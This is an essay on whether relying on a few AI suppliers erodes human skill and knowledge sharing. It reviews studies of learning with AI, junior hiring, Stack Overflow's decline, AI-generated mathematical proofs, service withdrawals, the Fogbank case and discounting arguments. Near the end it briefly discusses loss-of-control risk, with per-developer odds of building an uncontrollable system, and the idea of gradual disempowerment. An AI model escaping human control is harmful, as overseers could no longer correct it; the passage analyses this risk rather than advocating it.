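People in the top three rows learned about as much as those without AI, or more, and took only a few minutes longer than those who handed everything over to it. But the participants chose how to work, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. The 86 per cent comes from only two people. Shen and Tamkin told everybody to finish as fast as they could, which may have encouraged participants to hand the work over. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although InfoQ and Anthropic both call them mostly junior. The research came from Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and had no obvious interest in this result.

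A longer trial, with patent lawyers, found gains. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter, reports that David Autor and colleagues randomly gave some of 133 lawyers at 11 American firms an AI drafting tool for three months. Everyone then did a task without AI, and the lawyers who had used the tool did better than the rest by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to lift an average lawyer to about the 63rd percentile.

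The lasting gain came from the senior lawyers, who had an advantage of 0.45 standard deviations. The juniors had gained most while they had the tool but showed no average gain without it. Their results were also more often either good or poor than those of juniors who had never used it. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, lists Google staff among the investigators and describes training in how best to use AI for drafting patents, which many lawyers elsewhere will not get.

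*When the Scaffold Stays On*, by Song Yao, covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so the study relied on possible signs of use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick attempts to fix errors. After ChatGPT came out, ordinary users who showed stronger signs improved more slowly. Those whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6 per cent of the average gain.

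Users who had taken part in two elite competitions that ban AI showed no significant slowdown. Among users who joined in the AI era and reached the student competition, those who shifted more towards the AI-like pattern tended to have higher team scores. Yao's interpretation is that the AI-free qualifying rounds filtered out people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving those who practised with it. However, people also solve more problems at the first attempt as they become better programmers, which could explain the competition result even if AI played no part.

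### When people learned more with AI

In several cases, people became more skilled after using AI. In their customer support study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also looked at outages of the AI assistant. During these, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. When it was working, they had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it.

Chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, according to research by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) that Yao cites. The computer took the place of a human opponent, so the player still had to do all the thinking. Reyes reports a randomised experiment in higher education in which students learned more with generative AI. They spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information, so they seem to have put the saved effort into another part of the work.

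The patent trial suggests that people need some expertise before AI can teach them much, and in Japan too, the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved most in their work without the tool. This can't be a general rule, because weaker chess players gained more than strong ones. In the cases where people gained skill, they kept doing the thinking that the skill consists of. In a survey of 1,943 American workers that Yao cites, people who felt that AI complemented their effort reported working harder after it arrived, while those who felt that it replaced their effort did not.

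It is unclear which kind of use is more common. Outside researchers who studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026 found that users set the direction in about three-quarters of them, The Signal reports. But people can set the direction without practising a skill, just as a manager who directs her staff may forget how to do their work. In the Brookings essay, a university professor describes students asking for the solution to a problem set instead of a hint.

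### Fewer beginners

People also lose practice if nobody hires them. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025.

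Experienced workers showed no such gap. Young workers fell behind mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more left. The decline was greatest where people use AI to do a task rather than to help with it. Employment also fell among young workers in jobs that rely on written-down knowledge, while it grew among experienced workers in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. These findings fit the idea that AI is replacing beginners.

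The rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023, technology firms' heavy hiring during the pandemic, and the effect of remote work on who gets jobs could also explain part of the pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after they allowed for interest rates and remote work and left out technology firms and computer occupations. It kept widening well after interest rates peaked. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and some of the divergence began before many people used generative AI. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring vary with the method. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

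Young people in general have struggled to find work. Unemployment among new American graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. The Signal notes that only 1.9 per cent of workers quit their jobs in July 2026, and when few people leave, firms have few posts to fill. A shortage of openings would hurt beginners in every occupation, so it doesn't easily explain why those in exposed jobs did so much worse than others of the same age.

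Comparing firms gives better evidence of cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger, whose work Brookings summarises, used CVs and job adverts covering 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. Firms that adopted generative AI cut their junior hiring sharply compared with firms that didn't, while their senior employment hardly changed. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) cites a British study with similar results, in which AI-using firms also lowered starting pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, found little effect on base pay. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that is cutting costs may both adopt AI and hire fewer juniors.

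Training fewer beginners would take a long time to cause a shortage of experts. If the trade with 1,000 experienced engineers in the earlier example trained 19 per cent fewer beginners, it would still have about 924 engineers after ten years and would eventually settle at 810. This assumes that the people who miss out on training don't learn the trade in some other way.

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), Enrique Ide models what those beginners would have learned. Young workers in his model do simple tasks alongside experts, pick up tacit knowledge from them, and pass it on when they are older. Automating the simple tasks raises output at once but leaves some young workers without contact with experts. Firms automate more than is best for society because the people who lose most are later generations, who have no part in the decision. This learning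 externality resembles the one in the knowledge-collapse model, but it works through jobs instead of individual effort.

Ide roughly estimates that automating entry-level work could lower long-run growth in American output per person by between 0.05 and 0.35 percentage points a year. If automation also raised output by 5 per cent straight away, output would fall below what it would have been without automation after about 14 years with the larger loss of growth, or almost a century with the smaller one. Whether the trade is a bad one therefore depends heavily on the size of the growth loss, which nobody has measured. Ide also finds that AI assistants can partly make up for the lost training by helping people who never acquired the skill, though they may give juniors less reason to acquire it.

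Something like Ide's mechanism has already occurred in hospitals without generative AI. Surgical robots let one expert control the operation from a console, which left trainees with less to do. Matthew Beane (2019), whom Yao cites, found that the approved way of learning surgery stopped working and that some trainees developed their own methods.

### Questions that people no longer post

Public knowledge sharing can decline even if everybody's skills stay the same. The best evidence comes from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then much less useful (*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, 2024). Six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on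 Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to those sites. They think the true effect is larger, since some people on the comparison sites will have used ChatGPT too.

The site was shrinking long before ChatGPT. Weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to about 60,000 by late 2022, and then to about 40,000 in the next six months. More than two-thirds of the decline up to mid-2023 came before ChatGPT, but the rest took six months instead of the almost three years it would have taken at the earlier rate.

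A decline in posts matters less if the missing ones were duplicates or questions already answered in manuals. In that case the average quality of the remaining posts should have risen, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes that posts received. Votes are only a rough guide to value, though, because a useful fix for a rare fault may get few. They also found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users, whereas Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that newer users accounted for most of the decline.

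Posts about the most widely used programming languages fell most, probably because ChatGPT was trained on more examples of them. That is mildly reassuring for people like the waterworks engineer, whose fault was too unusual for an early model to diagnose, though better models could change that. Burtch and colleagues also found no decline in programming communities on Reddit, where people come for company as well as answers.

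The same pattern appears in a weaker form on Wikipedia. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Liang Lyu, James Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write on the subject with articles that didn't. Among new and popular articles, the similar ones lost more edits and readers after ChatGPT's release. The comparison doesn't measure how much Wikipedia lost overall, and the effect could be smaller for older articles. The co-authors include Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, whose knowledge-collapse model predicts such a decline.

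Activity on both websites has fallen further since then. By May 2025 Stack Overflow was getting about as many new questions as in 2009, soon after it opened, according to the technology writer Gergely Orosz. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that people were viewing about 8 per cent fewer pages than a year earlier. It blamed AI answers and social media, and worried that fewer readers would mean fewer volunteers.

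The effect of AI is harder to isolate in 2026. Programmers in Russia and China now have strong models too, and AI has become very good at mathematics, so AI now affects the forums that served as a comparison. Private exchange of knowledge may also be moving to AI. The Signal reports a survey by the software company BambooHR of more than 1,600 salaried American workers, in which over a third said that knowledge now passes between people at work mainly through AI. These results are self-reported.

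AI can also help people share knowledge. Shan and Qiu (2026), whom Yao cites, found that Stack Overflow users with access to ChatGPT gave more but shorter answers. More answers don't help much if few people post questions, and a short answer may leave out the reasoning that the brewery engineer needed to adapt the fix to his own controller.

### What the comparisons leave out

Like the productivity experiments, these studies measure the use of AI, not the number of suppliers. The Turkish school study comes closest to showing what determines whether AI harms learning. Both groups of pupils with AI used the same model from the same company, but only one learned less than the textbook group. Changing the instructions removed the harm.

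Competition might even make such tutors rarer. The Brookings essay predicts that a model that answered a homework question with a hint would immediately lose the student to a competitor. A dominant supplier could give hints with less risk of losing students, although it has little reason to.

Stack Overflow is the case where concentration among AI providers could matter most. When a question moves from a public website to a private chat, the AI company may keep a record of the question and the answer, and other programmers can't read either. If a few large companies provide most of these chats, much of what programmers learn could end up in a few private collections. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured the fall in posts, but not what the companies gained or whether users benefited through better models.

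The other gap in the evidence is how long the studies lasted. The pupils had four practice sessions, the programmers less than an hour and the lawyers three months. The Norwegian, Japanese and Codeforces studies ran for more than a year and found little or no loss, but the colonoscopy tools did only a small part of the job and Yao could only guess who used AI. ChatGPT was only four years old at the end of 2026, so most people who now have ten years' experience in a skilled job learned its basics without a capable assistant.

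## Whether lost capacity can be replaced or rebuilt

If the next generation of engineers, doctors and mathematicians learns less than the last, the loss may matter little as long as AI can do what they would have done. If AI can't do it, or if people lose access to the AI, people will have to relearn the lost skills.

### What AI has added to mathematics

Mathematics offers the clearest test of whether AI can produce general knowledge, because a computer can check a proof once it is written in a formal language such as Lean. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. In nearly every case,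 a single AI agent worked from a single prompt. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, repeats a count that the release settled 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics.

The written manuscripts contained some mistakes. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that a day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one proof had a sign error, and revised 14 others. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version by then, but none of the withdrawn manuscripts did.

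On 18 October an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is that a wave can focus very sharply only briefly, so its focusing is much weaker at a typical moment. Human mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and settles two other central conjectures, Kakeya and Stein's restriction conjecture. It depends on an auxiliary equation that the model constructed, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026). The Lean version of the proof was ready the next day.

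On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the following day.

These results count against one form of the critic's third premise, that AI won't replace what people's distributed capacity does. AI can now add to a community's general knowledge, and in mathematics it does so quickly. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar had treated proofs as a likely exception to their theory of knowledge collapse. But in their model, everyone in the community can use knowledge as soon as it exists, and that isn't yet true of much of the new mathematics.

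### Who understands the proofs

Lean can show that a theorem follows from accepted mathematics without anyone understanding why. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it, and that pace is far too fast to follow an argument.

Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of the proof himself. According to his announcement, reproduced in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge picked the approach, which combined two ideas he had seen work together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the problem. Claude then went well beyond him. The mathematician James Maynard called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and noted that no human fully understands it yet, according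 to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand. Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo had spent nearly 12 years on his own attempt without AI, and published an unfinished draft on the same day.

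Almost everybody believed the Riemann hypothesis was true, so mathematicians wanted a proof partly for the new ideas they expected it to need. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains such ideas, but early impressions are promising. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, found mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, but the full proof looked completely different to him at first glance.

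A shorter proof can also be hard to learn from. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Yuen examined an AI proof in his own speciality. Pages of it were routine preparation, and the crucial step appeared deep in the paper without emphasis. He wrote that the Lean version gave him no understanding.

In September, OpenAI's models solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the accompanying paper contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports mathematicians' complaint that the AI companies' secrecy about new results makes needless errors more likely and could create an illusion of progress.

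OpenAI concedes that much work remains after a model finds a proof. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company called its October manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts, whom it called shepherds, to organise groups to make sense of them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI seeks no academic credit for the results, and the groups will get credit for the explanations they write. Two of the three people who proposed the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems, are among the shepherds of its disproof. This arrangement relies on a supply of people who know the subject deeply, and AI did not train any of them.

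Experts are also needed to judge what a correct theorem is about. One of the October results concerned quantum field theory, the mathematics behind particle physics, and OpenAI described part of it as completing the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a physics blog post, objects that the construction lacks the Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model, and so has nothing to do with it. Lean can't settle this dispute because it can't check whether a theorem describes the physics people care about. Other physicists couldn't check OpenAI's description for about a month because the group OpenAI had chosen kept the 1,147-page manuscript private.

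However, the need for human explainers may shrink. AI can already explain papers to students, and a model that can find a proof may soon be able to write a good textbook chapter on it. Engineers also use many theorems without knowing the proofs. Human understanding matters most where somebody has to decide whether a result answers the question people meant to ask, since an AI that misunderstood the question could also explain the wrong answer convincingly.

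### Who chooses the questions

Riemann, Sogge and others posed the best-known problems that AI solved in 2026, and generations of researchers worked out which were important and how they were connected. The list of 4,000 problems came from OpenAI, which told the model to resolve each one even if it was open. These results show that AI is good at solving problems, but they are weaker evidence of whether it can decide which problems are worth posing.

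AI also contributes to this part of research. Kaneenika Sinha, a mathematician in Pune, told The Indian Express that she uses it to brainstorm research questions (*‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*). If AI models get better at choosing problems, the case for relying on them will get stronger, but researchers may still ask a narrower range of questions. One young researcher who found AI helpful had missed some obvious observations because the model hadn't suggested them, and wrote, "If you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th".

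The number of suppliers matters more here than it did for skills. OpenAI executives told Axios that solving Navier-Stokes took about 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars (*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). The company started after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two other famous problems. Few university departments could spend that much on one question, so a few companies now decide which very expensive questions get attempted. The October results were much cheaper, though, and a mathematician with access to the same model could have tried her own list of questions.

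That access can be hard to get. *Getting Access*, from the same physics blog, describes a small group of American theorists that is arranging preferred access to the leading laboratories' models. The blogger heard about this second-hand, so some details may be wrong. But more suppliers, or public computing for universities, could reduce unequal access.

### Whether young mathematicians will stay

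A field needs new people to understand its results and choose its questions. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. When they asked whether the chance of staying in academic mathematics had changed over the past couple of months, 69.9 per cent said it had fallen. Only 9 per cent said it had risen, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. About three-quarters expected AI to make a permanent university job harder to get, and 59 per cent worried about whether mathematics would still be a rewarding career in ten years, the Hindi news site Aaj Tak reports in *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*

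Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the survey wasn't a rigorous study. They sent it out through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. They didn't ask how much people's chance of staying had changed, so a lower chance can mean a fall from 90 to 80 per cent. Almost everybody replied before the October release, however, so opinion may have worsened since.

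The more than 20 mathematicians interviewed in July for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* were more hopeful. Many expected AI to complement their work, and others argued that solving open problems was only one of the field's purposes. But the interviews took place at a major conference before the results of August and September, and some interviewees were prominent professors with secure jobs.

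Some of the survey's written answers describe young researchers practising less when AI is available. One respondent used to struggle through difficult arguments in papers, but now sometimes asks AI for the steps and finds it harder each time to work without it. Another said an adviser expected heavy use of AI, which left little time to learn in the older, slower way. Others reported gains. One could understand papers much faster without waiting to ask an expert, and another spent less time on minor details and more on how the parts of an argument fit together. These are individual impressions, and the studies of skills in other fields show that people can misjudge what they are learning.

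Some respondents had stopped sharing unfinished work, which is more worrying for distributed problem-solving. They feared that somebody would give their problem to an AI and publish the answer first. One said it was no longer safe to list open problems at the end of a paper. Such lists are an easy way for mathematicians to tell strangers what to work on next, much like questions on a programming forum, and this channel can be lost even if people keep all their skills.

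### A discovery that others may have made first

Biologists have a similar worry about sharing their work with AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, about 950 agents searched a large DNA database for 21 hours, narrowed the candidates to 3,500 and then to the 20 most interesting, and noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside one enzyme. An experienced scientist can take weeks or months to do such an analysis. Nobody has yet established what the system does.

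Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same system for four years and had found the key pattern more than a year earlier. They hadn't published it, but they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared their main findings with it. He worried that Anthropic might have trained later models on this material. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't see them. There is no established evidence that Mestre's work reached the model.

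Even if Claude worked entirely on its own, it relied on DNA that researchers had collected from oceans, soil and elsewhere and put in databases. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier work had identified the enzyme itself, and claims only to have noticed the pattern beside it, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* Mathematicians found something similar when they examined an OpenAI proof. Melanie Wood told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the proof contained ideas very like some in the literature but didn't credit them. Every researcher builds on others, so the results are no less real, but AI's output in these fields can't be treated as a replacement for the people who gather samples and publish half-finished ideas, at least until AI systems gather their own evidence.

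Suspicion could do damage even if Anthropic's account is accurate. A company that supplies a research assistant and also competes for discoveries gives its customers a reason to hide their best ideas. *Getting Access* describes a physics workshop that closed some sessions to people connected with AI companies for this reason. A researcher can avoid the risk by running an open-weight model on her university's computers, though that model may be weaker. Companies could help by letting outside auditors check that customers' conversations are not used for training or shared with the companies' scientists.

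### What happens when access stops

A society that relies on AI to replace lost skills needs the AI to remain available. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers didn't get them back until 1 July. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the legal publication Lawfare also reported that OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 only three days before the order, so few customers can have reorganised their work around its newest models. The 19-day withdrawal is therefore a poor test of how dependent people have become, but it showed that a government can remove a company's best products at short notice.

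On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT's use of Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy until 28 April. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of professional developers in Italy and in other European countries, using records for more than 8,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that get round internet blocks rose at the same time, so part of the recovery probably came from people regaining access to ChatGPT.

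Their follow-up paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and found a more mixed result. Less experienced Italian developers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced developers became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps the less experienced developers had been losing time on ChatGPT's mistakes, which were common in early 2023. The 50% drop in the first paper therefore isn't a reliable estimate of what developers would lose today. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so nobody in Italy had used it long enough to forget much.

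Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that trading in American shares fell when ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just published news. Investors seem to have been using it to interpret announcements. The drop shows that losing the tool affected them, but not that they had become worse at reading announcements themselves.

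The drop in output during an interruption combines these two losses. Suppose an engineer fixed ten faults a month before she had AI, fixes 15 with it, and fixes eight while the service is down. Her output has fallen by seven, but five of those are the gain from having the tool. The other two are a decline from her output before AI, through lack of practice or because her employer has reorganised the work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could make this comparison in their customer support study, and found that agents were still faster during outages than before they had the assistant. Few studies of interruptions have the earlier records needed to do the same.

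OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers said they would give up a median of 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. This implies that they think six people with agents are worth at least ten without them, or about 1.7 people each. The question was hypothetical and the respondents build the product, so the answer shouldn't be taken as a measured productivity gain. But a team of ten that really made the trade would have only six people left if the agents stopped working, and would then be worse off than if it had never used them.

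### How far a second supplier helps

A second supplier is good protection against ordinary breakdowns. If each of two services is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, a customer who can use either will have no service for less than an hour a year, compared with 88 hours for a customer with only one. But the leading AI companies rent computers from some of the same cloud firms. If a tenth of each service's downtime came from a shared cause, the customer with two would have no service for about nine and a half hours a year.

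A backup model also has to work for the customer's tasks. Changing models means rebuilding tools and testing again, so a company is safer if it regularly sends some of its work to the backup. Having two American suppliers offers little protection against a US government order that covers both.

An open-weight model protects against more of these dangers. Once a firm has downloaded the weights, the maker can't raise the price or change or withdraw the model. A government would find it hard to remove copies already on thousands of computers. But a firm without the hardware for the strongest open models still depends on whoever hosts them, and any copy will grow out of date if developers stop publishing new weights.

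An older model that is always available may be a good enough reserve for a firm that needs AI to keep operating. A hospital could keep an open model to read scans if its usual service failed, and accept that it would miss slightly more abnormalities. Such a reserve is dependable only if the staff have used it recently.

Neither remedy restores human skill. A reliable backup might even leave radiologists with less practice, because outages would no longer force them to read scans without AI. The hospital therefore needs a separate plan for its staff, such as regular sessions without it.

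### Remaking a lost material

The US effort to remake a warhead material codenamed Fogbank shows what rebuilding lost capacity can involve. Fogbank, whose composition is secret, is part of the W76, a nuclear warhead carried on submarine missiles. A plant in Tennessee made it until the end of the 1980s. The government needed more when it decided to extend the life of the warheads.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension Program* (2009) that by 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, had recognised Fogbank as a major risk to the programme. The NNSA had kept few records of how the plant made the material, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. It decided to make Fogbank again because it had done so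 before, but it had to build a new facility. The difficulties caused $69 million in cost overruns and delayed the first refurbished warhead by at least a year, from September 2007 to September 2008.

The missing records were only part of the problem. The first Fogbank made at the new facility was faulty, and a 2009 article in *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, published by the Los Alamos National Laboratory, traced the faults to the lack of an impurity that the material needed. A modern cleaning process was removing the substance in one ingredient that had produced this impurity in the original material. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s hadn't known that the substance mattered, so they couldn't have written it down or told their successors. An AI trained on every document and interview from the old plant would have learned the same incomplete recipe.

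This is partly encouraging, because the agency recovered the skill and its engineers ended up understanding the process better than the original workers had. The $69 million was affordable for a programme to refurbish a large part of the country's nuclear arsenal, but it covers only the overruns, not the planned cost of the new facility or the years of work before the delay.

The agency also had advantages that a declining trade may lack. It knew exactly what it had lost, because existing warheads contained the material, and it had a deadline and a budget. Most importantly, the chemists and engineers who solved the problem had never made Fogbank but had kept their general skills, and rebuilding one technique is much easier when the surrounding knowledge is intact. In the knowledge-collapse model, a community that has fallen below its tipping point can't recover even if it gives up AI. The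 closest real equivalent would be a country that had lost most of its chemists.

AI could make lost skills easier to rebuild. In the Turkish school experiment, an AI tutor gave students hints without harming their learning, and a trade that had neglected its skills could use similar tutors to train people faster. This wouldn't help if people were rebuilding because they had lost access to AI, unless they had kept a copy of an open model.

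Training people still takes time that money can't fully shorten. A mathematician usually spends about five years on a doctorate and several more as a postdoc, so a university that stopped admitting doctoral students in 2027 and resumed in 2032 would have few new researchers before the 2040s. Baker (2026), a mathematician who uses AI enthusiastically in his own work, thinks the urgent question is how to protect what people could destroy irreversibly (*Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*). One respondent to the mathematicians' survey suggested that supervisors keep giving doctoral students small problems that AI could solve. The respondent explained that their own first paper came from a tedious calculation an older student needed done, and that it led to a mentor for the rest of the doctorate.

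## Arguments over whether concentration is acceptable

Rebuilding a lost skill takes years and costs money. A defender of concentration can reply that the gains from AI arrive sooner and will cover that cost. Checking this requires comparing amounts that arrive at different dates. Economists do this by discounting, which gives an amount less weight the later it arrives.

### A gain now against a loss later

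Suppose that relying on AI raises output by a share g, starting today and lasting for ever. The loss of human capacity lowers output by a share L, starting in year T and also lasting for ever. At a discount rate of r, a unit of output t years from now counts as e^(−rt) units today. Over all future years, the gain is worth g/r and the loss L × e^(−rT)/r. The two are equal when

L = g × e^(rT).

If AI adds 2 per cent to output and the loss starts in 20 years, the loss must exceed 3.6 per cent of output to outweigh the gain at a discount rate of 3 per cent. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, it need only exceed 2.4 per cent. The gain continues after the loss begins, so a loss of 3.6 per cent would leave society 1.6 per cent poorer than it would have been without AI.

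| Years until the loss begins | Break-even loss at r = 1% | Break-even loss at r = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 3.3% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 40% |

The choice of discount rate, r, makes a small difference over ten years but determines the answer over a century. Since the gain and the loss are shares of a growing economy, r should be the return on investment minus the growth rate. With returns of 3 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, r is 1 per cent.

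In the formula, the loss arrives all at once, but in Enrique Ide's model of lost apprenticeships it builds up every year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a loss that starts now cancels the 2 per cent gain if it grows by 0.06 percentage points a year. At a rate of 1 per cent, 0.02 points a year is enough. The gain would therefore outweigh the loss only at the 3 per cent rate and with Ide's lowest estimate, 0.05 points a year.

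### Paying for repair out of the gains

Discounting at 3 per cent assumes that society could invest the gain and earn 3 per cent on it. If it invested the whole 2 per cent for 20 years, the fund would be worth about 55 per cent of a year's output and would pay interest of 1.6 per cent of output a year. Together with the 2 per cent that AI still adds, that covers the break-even loss of 3.6 per cent. A society that saved only a tenth of the gain could cover a loss of about 2.2 per cent.

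Norway pays its oil revenue into a state fund, and its budget rule lets governments spend about 3 per cent of the fund each year. So it's plausible that early gains can pay for later repair, but somebody has to save the gains and spend them on repair. Money must also be able to buy the repair, and Fogbank's engineers recovered a lost skill partly because related skills had survived.

Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, doubt that anybody will do the saving, because promises of redistribution lack credibility when the people building AI do little now about who gets the money and the power. Even a scheme in which AI companies hand over windfall profits starts only after they have become very rich. Cash payments to the public can also backfire, because firms with market power may raise their prices in response. The best answer for a defender of concentration is to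 start the fund now, since a law that already collects money is more credible than a promise.

The warning that repair is needed may also come late. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) compares the loss of skill to a debt. A firm sees AI producing plausible work, concludes that it has replaced its staff's abilities, and hires fewer beginners. Output holds up, but the firm loses the people who understand its systems and could train others. It may notice only when something breaks. Rohde offers no new data, and some of his evidence comes from weaker tools, including METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down, which did not last. But the accounting problem doesn't depend on weak tools, because a firm's accounts record the wages it saved but not the skills it lost.

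### The comparison with earlier tools

Defenders of centralised AI compare it to the calculator, which ended most arithmetic by hand, a loss few people regret. They argue that people are again giving up a skill and moving on to harder work.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reply in *Gradual Disempowerment* that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to the more complex ones that remained. A calculator, for example, still needed somebody who understood when to multiply and what the answer meant. If AI can do the complex tasks too, there may be no tasks left for people to move to.

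The record of earlier tools is also less reassuring than the example of the calculator suggests. Siddarth and colleagues describe research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that separates two effects of technology, displacing workers from tasks and creating new ones for them. In the United States these effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, and workers' share of income held steady. Afterwards displacement sped up, new tasks came more slowly, and workers' share fell. Siddarth and colleagues mainly blame the turn towards automation, but also market power and weaker regulation. Acemoglu co-wrote the essay and produced much of this evidence, so other economists may rank the causes differently.

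The dispute depends mainly on whether AI will create enough new work that people can do better than AI. In late 2026 people still do most jobs, and it is only a forecast that AI will outdo them at nearly everything. A defender who expects new kinds of work can reasonably rely on the calculator analogy, but it doesn't support one who expects AI to do almost all cognitive work, as many AI enthusiasts do.

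### Whether a few systems are easier to oversee

Defenders of concentration can also argue from safety, which doesn't depend on its effect on output. Each additional developer of very powerful AI adds another chance of an accident or theft. If each developer had an independent 5 per cent chance of building a system it couldn't control, the risk that at least one would do so would be 14 per cent with three developers and 40 per cent with ten.

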